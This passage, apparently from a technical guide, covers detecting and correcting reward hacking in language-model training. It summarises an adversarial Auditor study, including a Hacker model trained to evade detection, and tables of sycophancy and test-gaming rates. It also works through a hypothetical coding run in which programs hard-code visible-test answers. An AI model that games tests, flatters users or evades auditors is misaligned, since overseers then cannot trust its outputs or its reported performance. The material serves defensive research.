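With a quarter of accepted outputs audited, the projected correction needed only 72 labels per run on average. Projection made learning faster, with 85.0% correct after five rounds of full auditing compared with 65.6% without it, but it did not improve the final result. An engineer could therefore start without projection, which in plain gradient ascent means subtracting λ/ρ from the reward of each audited error. When every accepted output is audited and λ = 1, this is the same as training on the true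 label.

This is strong evidence that a few true labels can reverse an exploit, but the exploit was a single, easily learned trick and the labels were exact. All the runs had a KL coefficient of zero, so they do not show how the correction would interact with a KL penalty.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

Auditing by hand takes a lot of work, so another approach trains a classifier to do it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two networks against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model trained with PPO to score highly on the reward model without being detected. The Auditor uses the activations in the reward model's last layer before the score to estimate the probability A that an output is genuine.

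The Auditor's genuine examples are answers that people preferred, checked against a measure of true performance for each task. Its examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but some high-scoring Hacker outputs are simply good. Beigi and colleagues therefore select them with the score

(1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker outputs have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. C measures how closely the change in activations follows the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. With G at 2, the score is 0.2 when C is 0.9 and 1.6 when C is 0.2, so the method selects outputs that gain reward in a different way from the answers people preferred.

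In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and ordinary training uses the reward r · A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring outputs, the reward model scored genuine outputs and exploits almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor gave them average A values of 0.89 and 0.21. At γ = 2, outputs with those A values would keep 79% and 4% of their reward.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming is how often it manipulates or hard-codes tests.

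| Training | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Test gaming (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| PPO with Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

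The KL penalty reduced exploitation but made the model less useful. The Auditor reduced exploitation much more, with almost no loss of usefulness. The Auditor runs also had a KL penalty, with β = 0.05. Test gaming was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

When the Auditor classifies an exploit as genuine, the exploit keeps its reward and training reinforces it. The Auditor no longer learns in the second stage, so the mistake can persist. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to remain reliable because it trained against a model trained to evade it. That is plausible for exploits the Hacker found but much less so for new kinds, since an Auditor trained on sycophancy or length did little better than chance at detecting test gaming. Auditors with only 5 to 10 million parameters also detected exploits poorly and left much of the exploitation in place.

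The opposite mistake is to remove reward from good outputs. A genuine output with A = 0.21 would lose 96% of its reward at γ = 2, and raising γ too far made the trained models less useful. Multiplication also works only when rewards are positive. The same A would raise a reward of −2 to −0.09, so the penalty would favor the outputs it was meant to discourage.

The reported error rates, between 4% and 9%, are probably optimistic. On sycophancy, they imply that the Auditor ranks a random genuine output above a random exploit at least 85% of the time, but the paper reports 82% elsewhere. The two figures must come from different test sets, and the outputs of a new policy could be even harder to classify. An engineer who uses an Auditor should therefore also check its decisions against true labels.

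### The order of checks

For most runs, a reasonable order is:

1. Log every part of the reward separately, including the KL term.
2. Compare the run with one at β = 0 and otherwise identical settings.
3. Compare true reward between checkpoints with equal KL divergence.
4. Look at total KL per output and read the highest-reward outputs.
5. Spend fresh human or held-out labels on accepted outputs.

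The third check also needs true labels, so it is best to save checkpoints and set aside a labelling budget before training starts.

Suppose a team trains a model to write programs of about 600 tokens. The reward is 1 for passing a set of visible tests, plus a small bonus for a clear explanation, minus a KL penalty with β = 0.02. For each checkpoint below, the team runs hidden tests on 200 randomly chosen programs that passed the visible ones. The last row is the visible-test pass rate multiplied by the share of those 200 programs that were correct.

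| Measure | Reference | β = 0.02, early | β = 0.02, final | β = 0, middle | β = 0, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes visible tests | 40% | 52% | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| Explanation bonus | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Total KL (nats) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reward | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Wrong, out of 200 audited | 20 | 30 | 120 | 114 | 140 |
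| Correct programs, share of all outputs | 36% | 44% | 28% | 28% | 24% |

The penalised run looks healthy without the last two rows, because reward rises steadily and the KL divergence of 6 nats is within the 0 to 10 range that Hugging Face recommends.

### Working through the run

The separate logs show that, between the reference and the final penalised policy, the tests added 0.30 to the reward, the bonus added 0.10 and the KL penalty subtracted 0.12. The KL estimate is positive, so the policy isn't gaining reward from the penalty, as it could if the estimate were negative. The team should look at the tests first because they added the most reward.

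When the reward is a single learned score, the log has no separate components to examine. *IR^3* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs a reward function by comparing the trained model's outputs with those of baseline models, then splits the score into contributions from individual features. Using these features, the method identified reward-exploiting outputs with over 90% precision.

The penalty had little effect compared with β = 0. It lowered the pass rate from 80% to 70%, but the difference in correct programs, 28% against 24%, is within sampling error because each figure has a margin of about 5 points. Both policies are clearly worse than the reference.

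In other runs, this comparison can show that the penalty made results worse. In Li and colleagues' toy multiplication task, raising β to 0.3 stopped training from reducing the share of wrong accepted answers, and final accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%.

At 6 nats, the penalised and unpenalised policies both write correct programs 28% of the time. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but its effect came too late. The early checkpoint at 2 nats is the best of the five, with 44% of its programs correct.

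That checkpoint also shows why the share of errors among accepted outputs is not enough by itself. The share rose from 10% to 15% while the policy was still improving, because the policy's pass rate rose faster than its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which weak tests inflated training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2.

The KL figures look normal. A total of 6 nats over 600 tokens averages 0.01 nats per token. Accepted errors rose from 4% of all outputs to 42%, but that change alone can require as little as 0.7 nats, which subtracts only 0.014 from the reward at β = 0.02. The team learns more by reading the outputs. Suppose 41 of the 50 highest-reward programs simply return the expected values for the visible tests, along with a long explanation. The team then knows what the exploit is, but still needs the random audit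 to find out how common it is.

Labels should come from the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, because a verifier's error rate can change with the outputs it checks. One verifier in their review correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Even if 200 random audits find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. Labeling a few rejected outputs would also show how many correct programs the tests reject, which the last row of the table leaves out.

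The labels should come from a source independent of the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains a policy against one judge and evaluates it with three others from different model families. Adding more judges may help less than it seems to, since Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges were worth about two independent votes.

A stricter automatic check is often better where one exists. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* rewrites logic problems in an equivalent form, so that an answer based on a real rule still passes and a shortcut fails. For programs, hidden tests with new inputs catch shortcuts in the same way.

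The team can then return to the checkpoint at 2 nats and repair the tests, starting with flaws that can be exploited on many problems. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed the same number of accepted errors from their verifier. Removing one wrong answer that was accepted on every prompt led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate the gap was 38 points, and the verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case. Hard-coding the expected values works on any problem with visible tests, so the team should block it before fixing bugs that affect a single problem. Any hidden tests that the team adds to the reward can no longer measure true reward, so the next run needs a new hidden set.
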